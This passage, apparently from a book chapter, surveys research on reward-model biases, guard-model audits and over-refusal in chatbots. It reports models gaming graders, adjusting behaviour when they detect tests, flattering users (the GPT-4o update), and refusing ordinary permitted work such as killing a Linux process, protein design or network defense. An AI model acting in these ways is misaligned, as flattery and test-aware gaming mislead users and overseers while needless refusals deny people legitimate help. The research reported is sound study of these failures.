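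A follow-up from September 2026 asks how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved an upper limit for a simplified case in which the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL, the achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to

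√(the smaller of ln M and K)

Letting K grow far beyond ln M brings no further real improvement and risks over-optimization. In tests on up to 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, the formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the results.

The limit grows with the square root of ln M, so adding data raises it slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million only doubles ln M, which raises the limit by a factor of √2, or about 41 percent. A company can't expect to remove the problem just by collecting more preferences of the same kind.

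### What labelers choose and what reward models learn

A reward model can also accurately learn a preference that its developers didn't want. Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarize news articles and Reddit posts, using 60,000 human choices. Labelers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 84 percent of the articles and 96 percent of the posts. But the model mostly copied, taking 98 percent of the sentences in its news summaries straight from the article. Labelers liked summaries that simply copied the first three sentences even better.

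Labelers had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but none against copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate. Copied sentences are also quick to check, so labelers in a hurry may have favored them. Ziegler and colleagues warned against relying on the same labelers to train and evaluate a model, since good results would then show only that the model has learned what those labelers choose.

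Later, *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined which features of a text raise a reward model's score. It studied an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project before and after training on 160,800 pairs of chatbot conversations published by Anthropic. In each pair, a person had preferred one conversation to the other. GPT-4 Turbo labeled every conversation for 19 features, and the researchers estimated how many points each feature added to the score with the others held constant.

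After training, the reward model scored a harmless conversation 2.09 points higher than a harmful one, on a scale that ran from −8.5 to 6.2. Before training, it had scored harmless conversations 0.85 points lower. Eloquence still added 0.81 points, down from 1.40. The five features that raised the score most were harmlessness, helpfulness, eloquence, protecting privacy and positive sentiment. So the reward model had learned the values its developers intended, but it also rewarded positive sentiment.

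The reward model gave the higher score to the conversation that people had rejected in 26 percent of the pairs. Some of these errors probably came from the data. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73 percent of the pairs. Where it did find a difference, it agreed with the human choice in 86 percent of the pairs that the reward model got right both before and after training, but in only 34 percent of those that the reward model got wrong both times. This doesn't prove that the people were wrong, since two models can make the same mistake, but many of the choices must have been close.

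Revel and colleagues then had another model rewrite 1 percent of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with people fell from 74 to 71 percent. Of the features they examined, only changes in sentiment had a statistically significant effect. The odds of a new error rose by 13 percent when the preferred text became less positive, and by 12 percent when the rejected text became more positive. These effects are small, but a score for helpfulness and harmlessness shouldn't depend on tone at all when the content is the same.

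### Flattery, length and vagueness

Sentiment is one of several surface features that affect learned preference scores. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five others: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers had GPT-4o write two answers to each of 100 questions, differing mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority judgment with those of four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preferences.

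People were slightly less likely to prefer an answer with more of one of these features (an average correlation of −0.12), while the reward models clearly favored such answers (+0.36). For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time, which is worse than chance. For lists, they disagreed only about 15 percent of the time.

The training data partly explain this. When only one of two answers used a list, people chose that answer 65.5 percent of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4 percent of the time. This slight preference may have had another cause, such as experts writing both more technically and more accurately. The choices used to train a reward model don't show which feature people were responding to, and jargon is easier for the model to detect than accuracy.

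Developers also use general-purpose language models as judges, and these showed a stronger bias toward flattery. The three that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose the more flattering answer about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people.

In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model extremely flattering. In one example Lambert gives, a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", and the model congratulated the user on "stepping into something very big". A sentiment classifier would probably have rated this reply highly. According to Lambert, preference data can encourage such replies if it favors supportiveness over accuracy.

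### The best and worst words in the vocabulary

Reward models have no list of entries to look through, but *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) produced such lists by having ten open models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma.

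One small Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "felicity", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest to words for rape and murder, Hitler's name, slurs and words for Black people. A Llama-based model by the same developer gave its highest score to "freedom". Its lowest scores went mostly to fragments of computer code, but "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score, below "jihadists".

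Most nouns would be odd answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, so a low score for "homosexuals" is not in itself a judgment about gay people. But there is no good reason for the word to rank below nearly all the meaningless code. Christian and colleagues suspect the reason is that the training data mention such groups mostly in unsafe or rejected answers. Perspective learned to score "I am a gay man" as toxic for much the same reason.

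Christian and colleagues also compared the scores with two sentiment lexicons, one of which rates words from −5 to +5. Positive words tended to score higher, as expected for this question. The scores also separated positive words more finely than negative ones. They think this may come from asking labelers which answer is better and never which is worse. If so, the reward model would be worst at telling bad answers apart, where safety depends on it most.

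Common words also tended to score higher, in several models even after the researchers accounted for sentiment. This suggested that some effects of pretraining persist in reward models, since developers usually build them from a language model that has already learned how often words occur.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested that idea with 54 versions of the question. Word lists can help audit the reward models that replaced them, and the study used two to sort the answers by the values expressed: MFD 2.0, the moral dictionary, and a list of words for individual achievement and for relationships. Llama-based reward models ranked words such as "success" higher, while Gemma-based ones favored words such as "friends". On the moral dictionary, Llama-based models favored authority and fairness, and Gemma-based models favored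 care, loyalty and sanctity.

The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preferences. The gap between the two narrowed only for about the first third of training. Roughly 100,000 comparisons or more were needed to remove most of the gap. Reward models built on a third model, Qwen, still differed from the others after that many. A pair of reward models by other developers showed a marked gap even after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their training method may have helped preserve it.

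Each comparison used reward models trained on the same people's preferences, so the differences between them must come from the language models the developers started with rather than from those people's values. However, the tests used one-word answers, and a difference in how two reward models rank "freedom" and "love" may matter less in a long answer about a practical topic such as tax forms.

### Context, corrections and written principles

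Reward models still have advantages over sentiment scores. When Christian and colleagues asked reward models for the *worst* thing ever, negative words scored higher than positive ones, whereas a lexicon gives "love" the same value whatever the question. The 2019 experiment also supports learning from people, since labelers clearly preferred the results of training on human choices to those of training on a sentiment classifier. In the SEAL tests, harmlessness affected the score far more than eloquence did.

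Developers can also correct a bias once they know about it. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs from the training data in which neither answer had a given fault, rewrote the rejected answer to include it, and trained the reward models further on the edited pairs. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and their performance on a standard test of reward models hardly changed. Disagreement fell most for vagueness (22.8 percentage points) and jargon (17.1). For lists and flattery, it rose by about 4 or 5 points because the correction went too far.

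As with Jigsaw's repair of Perspective, someone has to identify each fault before correcting it. Bharadwaj and colleagues knew what to look for because other researchers had already noticed long, vague and flattering answers. Nobody would have thought to include examples penalizing wedding parties before a model started writing about them. Training against a reward tends to uncover faults that ordinary texts rarely contain, so developers may have to train, inspect and correct repeatedly. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues recommended a similar process of collecting new human judgments in batches as the model's writing changes.

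Developers can also write down what a model should do. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, has been organized since October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Much of the earlier guidance on style is gone, because OpenAI reasons that more capable models need to use judgment in cases the instructions don't cover. By these values, telling a user that their business plan will fail can be a good answer, even though it would score poorly on sentiment. People outside the company can also read the principles and object to them, which they can't do with the billions of parameters in a reward model.

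Written principles don't replace scores as long as training requires a reward. A person or a model has to judge whether an answer was honest or showed care, and the model in training learns to satisfy that judge. The labelers in 2019 also had written principles and knew that a summary should be accurate and useful, but their choices still produced a model that copied. Written principles do make it easier to say what went wrong, and they give developers something to check the reward against.

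### Models that recognize the test

*Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) credits Christiano with inventing RLHF. He returned to these problems in November 2026 in the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto. He opened the first lecture by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, by which he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no longer stop them (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*).

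*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano worries that training gives models rewards for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) adds Christiano's point that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behavior to what they believe the evaluator wants.

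A model that can detect tests could write good answers whenever it predicts that a grader will check them and behave differently at other times. Collecting more human judgments would not reveal this, because the judges would see only the good answers. This would be a more serious problem than the wedding parties, which anyone could notice by reading a few of the model's stories. Training had made high-scoring endings more common without the model needing to detect that it was being scored.

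In the experiments with sentiment and preference scores, models repeatedly learned to produce what the score rewarded when this differed from what their developers wanted. This supports the starting point of a forecast of a takeover within three years, but it can't confirm the forecast. The experiments don't show whether more capable models will deliberately mislead their graders on a scale that threatens human control.

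In an interview with Patel that month, Christiano said that fixing exploitable rewards and building better graders would help for the next few generations of models. Beyond that, he thought no single current approach had a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence.

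## Guard models and refusals triggered by words

Many developers of public chatbots supplement training with a guard model, a classifier that checks the chatbot's inputs or outputs against a list of harms. Most guard models are language models, so they process whole sentences and should be able to distinguish "killing a person" from "killing time". Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that they usually can, but that their classifications still depend partly on which words appear.

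### How a guard model reaches a verdict

A guard model receives a text along with a written list of harms, such as violent crime, hate and violations of privacy. It labels the text "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, names the category of harm. The developer's software then acts on the verdict, for example by blocking the message. Unlike a blocklist, the list describes kinds of harm rather than specific words, so the model has to work out whether the text fits one of them.

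The category lists of guard models differ a good deal. Meta based the 14 categories of Llama Guard 3 on its own usage policy. MD-Judge, a guard model from academic research, has 66 categories in six domains. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard adds a third verdict, "controversial", for texts whose safety depends on context or policy.

In June 2026, Stranisci and colleagues published an audit of these three guard models and four pretraining filters, using sentences from the Common Crawl web archive. Of 257,210 sentences that none of the filters had flagged, the guard models flagged between 1.5 and 4.2 percent. The models differed in what they flagged as unsafe. More than two thirds of Llama Guard's verdicts concerned intellectual property or privacy, three quarters of MD-Judge's concerned toxicity and the portrayal of groups, and Qwen3Guard's most common category was nonviolent illegal acts.

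### Agreement with a word list

Two of the four filters were word lists: the Shutterstock list that Google used for C4, and a list of slurs from Hatebase. The other two were a toxicity classifier from the Dolma dataset and HateBERT, a language model trained further on posts from banned Reddit communities. Stranisci and colleagues measured how closely each filter agreed with each guard model, counting "controversial" as unsafe.

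Two systems that rarely flag anything will agree on most sentences by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For example, two students reviewed 500 of the audit's sentences and agreed on whether to keep or remove 85 percent of them. If each had removed one sentence in six at random, they would have agreed on (5/6)² + (1/6)², or 72 percent. Their kappa was therefore only (0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72), or 0.46.

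These are the kappas for the Shutterstock list and the guard models:

| | Llama Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard | – | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| MD-Judge | 0.34 | – | 0.60 |

MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed more with a list of mostly sexual words than with Llama Guard. Stranisci and colleagues conclude that guard models' decisions are strongly associated with the words on such lists, but the association doesn't show that the words caused the decisions. A guard model that understood every sentence perfectly would still flag a lot of pornography, which contains many of the listed words. The other three filters, including the list of slurs, agreed only weakly with the guard models.

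Single words don't explain all moderation mistakes. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025), researchers asked GPT-4o whether harmless comments were toxic. It was more likely to wrongly flag comments that contained an offensive term, but roughly half of the comments it wrongly flagged didn't contain one.

### Whose mentions the systems flagged

Stranisci and colleagues then compared how often each system flagged sentences mentioning different groups. The table gives percentages for cisgender people (those who are not transgender) and transgender people.

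| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 1.6 |
| Llama Guard | 21.5 | 38.1 | 1.8 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 1.6 |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 0.9 |
| Hatebase word list | 5.7 | 3.5 | 0.6 |

HateBERT flagged about 0.1 percent of both. The four systems that flagged mentions of transgender people more often also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Llama Guard, for instance, flagged 30.1 percent of the sentences mentioning women and 19.4 percent of those mentioning men.

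The percentages are so high because this comparison used only the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. That also makes the ratios harder to interpret, because in this set, sentences mentioning transgender people contained a Shutterstock word much more often than those mentioning cisgender people. If a guard model flagged 80 percent of sentences with such a word and 10 percent of the rest, whoever they mentioned, it would flag 44 percent of the cisgender mentions and 64 percent of the transgender ones, which is close to Qwen3Guard's actual result.

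Much of the gap could therefore come from the sexual vocabulary around the mentions of transgender people, or from sexual content that the vocabulary indicates, rather than from the mentions themselves. The flags could still be wrong, since a sentence about surgery or sex education can contain the same words. But adding harmless sentences that merely mention transgender people to the training data might then do little, while adding harmless sentences with sexual vocabulary might help more.

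The results for smaller groups are less reliable. The appendix doesn't give the number of sentences in each group, but it can be worked out from some of the percentages. All the figures for Eastern Europe fit a group of 63 sentences, of which Llama Guard flagged 28, or 44.4 percent, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The figures for people described as genderfluid or gender-nonconforming fit a group of only 55. The paper also states that all three guard models flagged non-binary people more often than men, but in the appendix, Llama Guard and MD-Judge have lower rates for non-binary people than for men.

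Central America had the most extreme rates. Llama Guard flagged 95.9 percent of the sentences mentioning it, compared with 26.2 percent for other regions, and the Shutterstock list flagged 99.3 percent. Hatebase flagged just 0.2 percent, so the group must have had at least 400 sentences. But ordinary writing about a region is unlikely to produce a rate of 99.3 percent, even among sentences that some filter had flagged. Many of the sentences probably came from similar pages, such as sex advertisements that name a country. If so, these rates are weak evidence of how guard models treat other writing about the region, such as a news report from Guatemala.

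### What two students would have kept

The two students, a man and a woman studying linguistics, decided whether to remove each of the 500 sentences from a training dataset. They would have kept 88.5 percent of the sentences the filters flagged and 91.3 percent of those the guard models flagged. For example, all three guard models flagged a sentence accusing the Democrats of using asylum to bring in large numbers of foreigners, but one of the students thought removing it would mean losing a political point of view.

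Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose more sentences on which the filters and guard models disagreed, so this result does not show that more than nine in ten of the guard models' flags were false alarms in general. Suppose people would keep 60 percent of the sentences that both kinds of system flag and 95 percent of those that only a guard model flags (both figures are invented). If half of a guard model's flags were of each kind, people would keep 77.5 percent of what it flagged. In a sample where nine tenths of its flags were disagreements, they would keep 91.5 percent.

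The students' own kappa implies that each of them kept about 83 percent of the sentences in the whole sample. They were no more likely to remove a sentence if a guard model had flagged it. The flags were therefore useless as a guide to the students' decisions in this sample, which is a worse result than the 91.3 percent alone would suggest, though it may also come from the choice of sentences.

The students also had a different task from the guard models. A guard model checks messages to or from a chatbot, and the audit gave it a sentence from the web as though a user had typed it. The students weighed the harm of keeping a document in training data against the harm of removing it. An escort advertisement might be acceptable as one page among billions in the training data even if a company doesn't want its chatbot to write one. Neither the students nor the guard models had the rest of the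 page.

The students also gave conflicting reasons for their decisions about sentences on sex work. They chose to remove 41 sentences for treating sex workers as commodities, but to keep 22 similar ones because removing them would make sex workers less visible. Stranisci and colleagues acknowledge that two annotators can't represent the range of opinion on harm, and call the annotation a first pass. The guard models were also fairly small, at 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones might do better.

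### Killing a computer process

A fairer way to test whether a word triggers a verdict is to keep the word and change its meaning. The best-known example comes from Llama 2 Chat, which Meta released in 2023. Lambert's *Lecture 9* recounts that a user asked how to "kill" a Linux process, which means to stop a running program, and the model refused to explain how to "harm or destroy Linux processes or any other living being". The chatbot itself refused, without a separate guard model.

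*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests such cases with 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, in ten groups of 25. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?") or a figure of speech, and some concern safe targets, such as weeds, or safe settings, such as video games. Others ask for definitions, historical facts or the private details of fictional characters. The test also includes 200 unsafe questions, written by changing the safe ones as little as possible, so "kill a Python process" became "kill a person". Without these, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

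Three of the researchers read the replies themselves. The table shows the percentage of questions each model refused fully and, after the plus sign, the percentage it refused partly. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions a model receives before the conversation.

| Model | Safe questions | Unsafe questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38.0 + 21.6 | 99.5 + 0.5 |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14.0 + 15.6 | 97.5 + 2.5 |
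| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8 + 0.8 | 23.5 + 12.5 |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6 + 9.2 | 87.5 + 9.0 |
| GPT-4 | 6.4 + 2.0 | 97.5 + 2.0 |

With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions about safe settings, such as how to build a weapon in Minecraft. It often recognized that the question was about a game and refused anyway. Mistral's safety prompt made it refuse far more unsafe questions, but also more safe ones. GPT-4 did well on both safe and unsafe questions, and most of its unnecessary refusals concerned the private details of fictional characters.

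Researchers also need to be careful about using words to detect refusals. Röttger and colleagues tried a program that looked for openings such as "I'm sorry". It counted GPT-4's answer to a question about disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal, because the answer began by saying sorry about the hamster.

### Why models learned to refuse harmless requests

Röttger and colleagues blamed the refusals on "lexical overfitting", meaning that the models had become too sensitive to certain words. They suspected that "killing" appeared mostly in harmful requests in Llama 2's training data, much as "gay" had appeared mostly in toxic comments in Perspective's. They couldn't check this because Meta hadn't published the data.

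Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested a related explanation by training models. Safety datasets usually answer a harmful request with a stock apology followed by a reason. They took 256 such examples, changed only the replies, and trained small models on each version along with ordinary instructions. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and its last column covers two sets of harmful requests.

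| Replies in the safety examples | XSTest safe questions answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Apology and reason | 39% | 2%, 2% |
| Apology only | 48% | 3%, 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2%, 6% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 80% | 4%, 5% |

The stock apology is the same for every harmful request, so a model can learn to produce it in response to a few typical words. To give a specific reason, such as counterfeiting, the model has to identify what the user is asking for. Removing the apology greatly reduced unnecessary refusals, with a small loss of safety on some tests. Word-triggered refusals therefore result at least partly from how developers write training examples, rather than from an unavoidable limit of language models.

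Harmless wording can also trigger a refusal, which a list of dangerous words would not predict. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) removed the explicitly harmful words from harmful training requests, leaving phrases such as "write a detailed plan for". In the models' internal representations, wrongly refused requests were closer to these phrases than correctly answered requests were.

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined how three models from 2024 responded to 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which student teams defend computer networks against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2 percent of the requests overall, including 30.5 percent of those containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2 percent of the others. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning, but they were different requests,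 and those with security terms may have been closer to real attacks in other ways too.

These rates imply that only about 5 percent of the requests contained a listed word, and that they accounted for about one refusal in eight. This explains why a program that predicted refusals from security terms and claims of authorization had an AUC of 0.57, barely better than guessing. One that used embeddings of the whole request reached 0.83. The models seem to have refused requests that resembled harmful ones in their general meaning, which is subtler than reacting to a word. But a defender's question about how an attack works will nearly always resemble an attacker's. Saying that the work was authorized didn't help. The models refused 21.8 percent of requests that included such a claim, compared with 11.6 percent of the rest.

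### How often leading models refuse now

Lambert writes that the story of refusals like Llama 2's "faded very fast", and developers' own figures support this for everyday requests. In 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23 percent of harmless requests on sensitive topics in Anthropic's tests, up from 0.05 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest rates of unnecessary refusal among recent models.

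Separate guard models make somewhat more mistakes. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its guard model, Arbiter, wrongly flagged 4.8 percent of XSTest's 250 safe questions, or about 12. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected 22 of 1,000 harmless requests designed to provoke refusals and 11 of 805 ordinary ones. The second rate, 1.4 percent, is low for a single user, but at that rate a service with a million harmless requests a day would wrongly reject about 14,000 of them.

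Refusals are much more common in specialized fields. In May 2026, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 requests for help with protein design. The requests came in sets of three, which posed the same task for an ordinary human protein, one from a dangerous germ, and one from an organism or toxin under the strictest controls. The table gives refusal rates for some of the models.

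| Model | Ordinary human proteins | Dangerous germs | Strictest controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

A low rate in the first column does not by itself show good judgment, because Llama 3.3 also answered nearly all of a separate set of requests that any safe model should refuse. Grok 4.20 came closest to refusing according to risk. GPT-5.5 refused more requests about ordinary human proteins than about proteins from dangerous germs, so something other than the protein's danger must have influenced its refusals.

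Claude's high refusal rates in *RefusalBench* don't necessarily contradict Anthropic's figures, which measure how the model itself responds to sensitive topics in general. In *RefusalBench*, 99.8 percent of the Claude models' refusals cited safety policy. Weidener and colleagues think this suggests a filter with a few standard replies rather than case-by-case reasoning by the model. The rates also depended on the task. For ordinary human proteins, the four Claude models together refused 10.1 percent of requests to predict a protein's structure and 83.6 percent of requests to design an enzyme. A filter that blocks a whole kind of work will produce such differences however users word their requests.

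### When false alarms are an acceptable price

Röttger and colleagues accepted some unnecessary refusals, arguing that they make a model less helpful but don't obviously cause harm. Developers make a stronger version of this argument about dangerous subjects. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the cost of answering a harmful request and C the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the cheaper choice on average if

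p > C / (C + H)

If answering a harmful request is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, it makes sense to block any request with more than about a 0.01 percent chance of being harmful. This policy could be right even if nearly all the requests it blocks are harmless.

Anthropic used this reasoning when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, saying it had tuned the model's safety classifiers cautiously and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Flagged requests went to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions.

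Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company had deliberately blocked almost all biology requests because misuse could be catastrophic and a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Sending a request to a weaker model also reduces C, since the user still gets an answer. In August, Anthropic added more detail about harmless uses to the classifier's written rules, then retrained it. In its tests, biology requests went to the weaker model about 85 percent less often. The retrained classifier was much less likely to flag questions about symptoms and lab results, but it still blocked professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design.

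The argument is sound, but only for requests that have some chance of being harmful. Refusing to explain how to stop a frozen program protects nobody. The argument also requires that extra refusals prevent some harm. In *RefusalBench*, the refusal rate for ordinary human proteins rose from 33.3 percent with Claude Opus 4.6 to 76.6 percent with 4.7, while the rate for the most dangerous category had already reached 100 percent. The benchmark therefore found no benefit to offset the large rise in refusals of ordinary requests, though the change may have stopped harmful requests of kinds that it didn't test.

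False alarms can also do more harm than developers assume. In the cyber defense competition, the models refused 43.8 percent of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3 percent of those about analyzing malware. A defender in the middle of an attack may have no time to look for help elsewhere. In automated protein research, one refusal can stop a series of steps.

Users can look for another tool only if they know that a check has limited their answer. Fable 5 also had restrictions on requests about developing advanced language models, which Anthropic estimated would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. According to Fortune (2026), the company later decided to make these restrictions visible to users and apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff".
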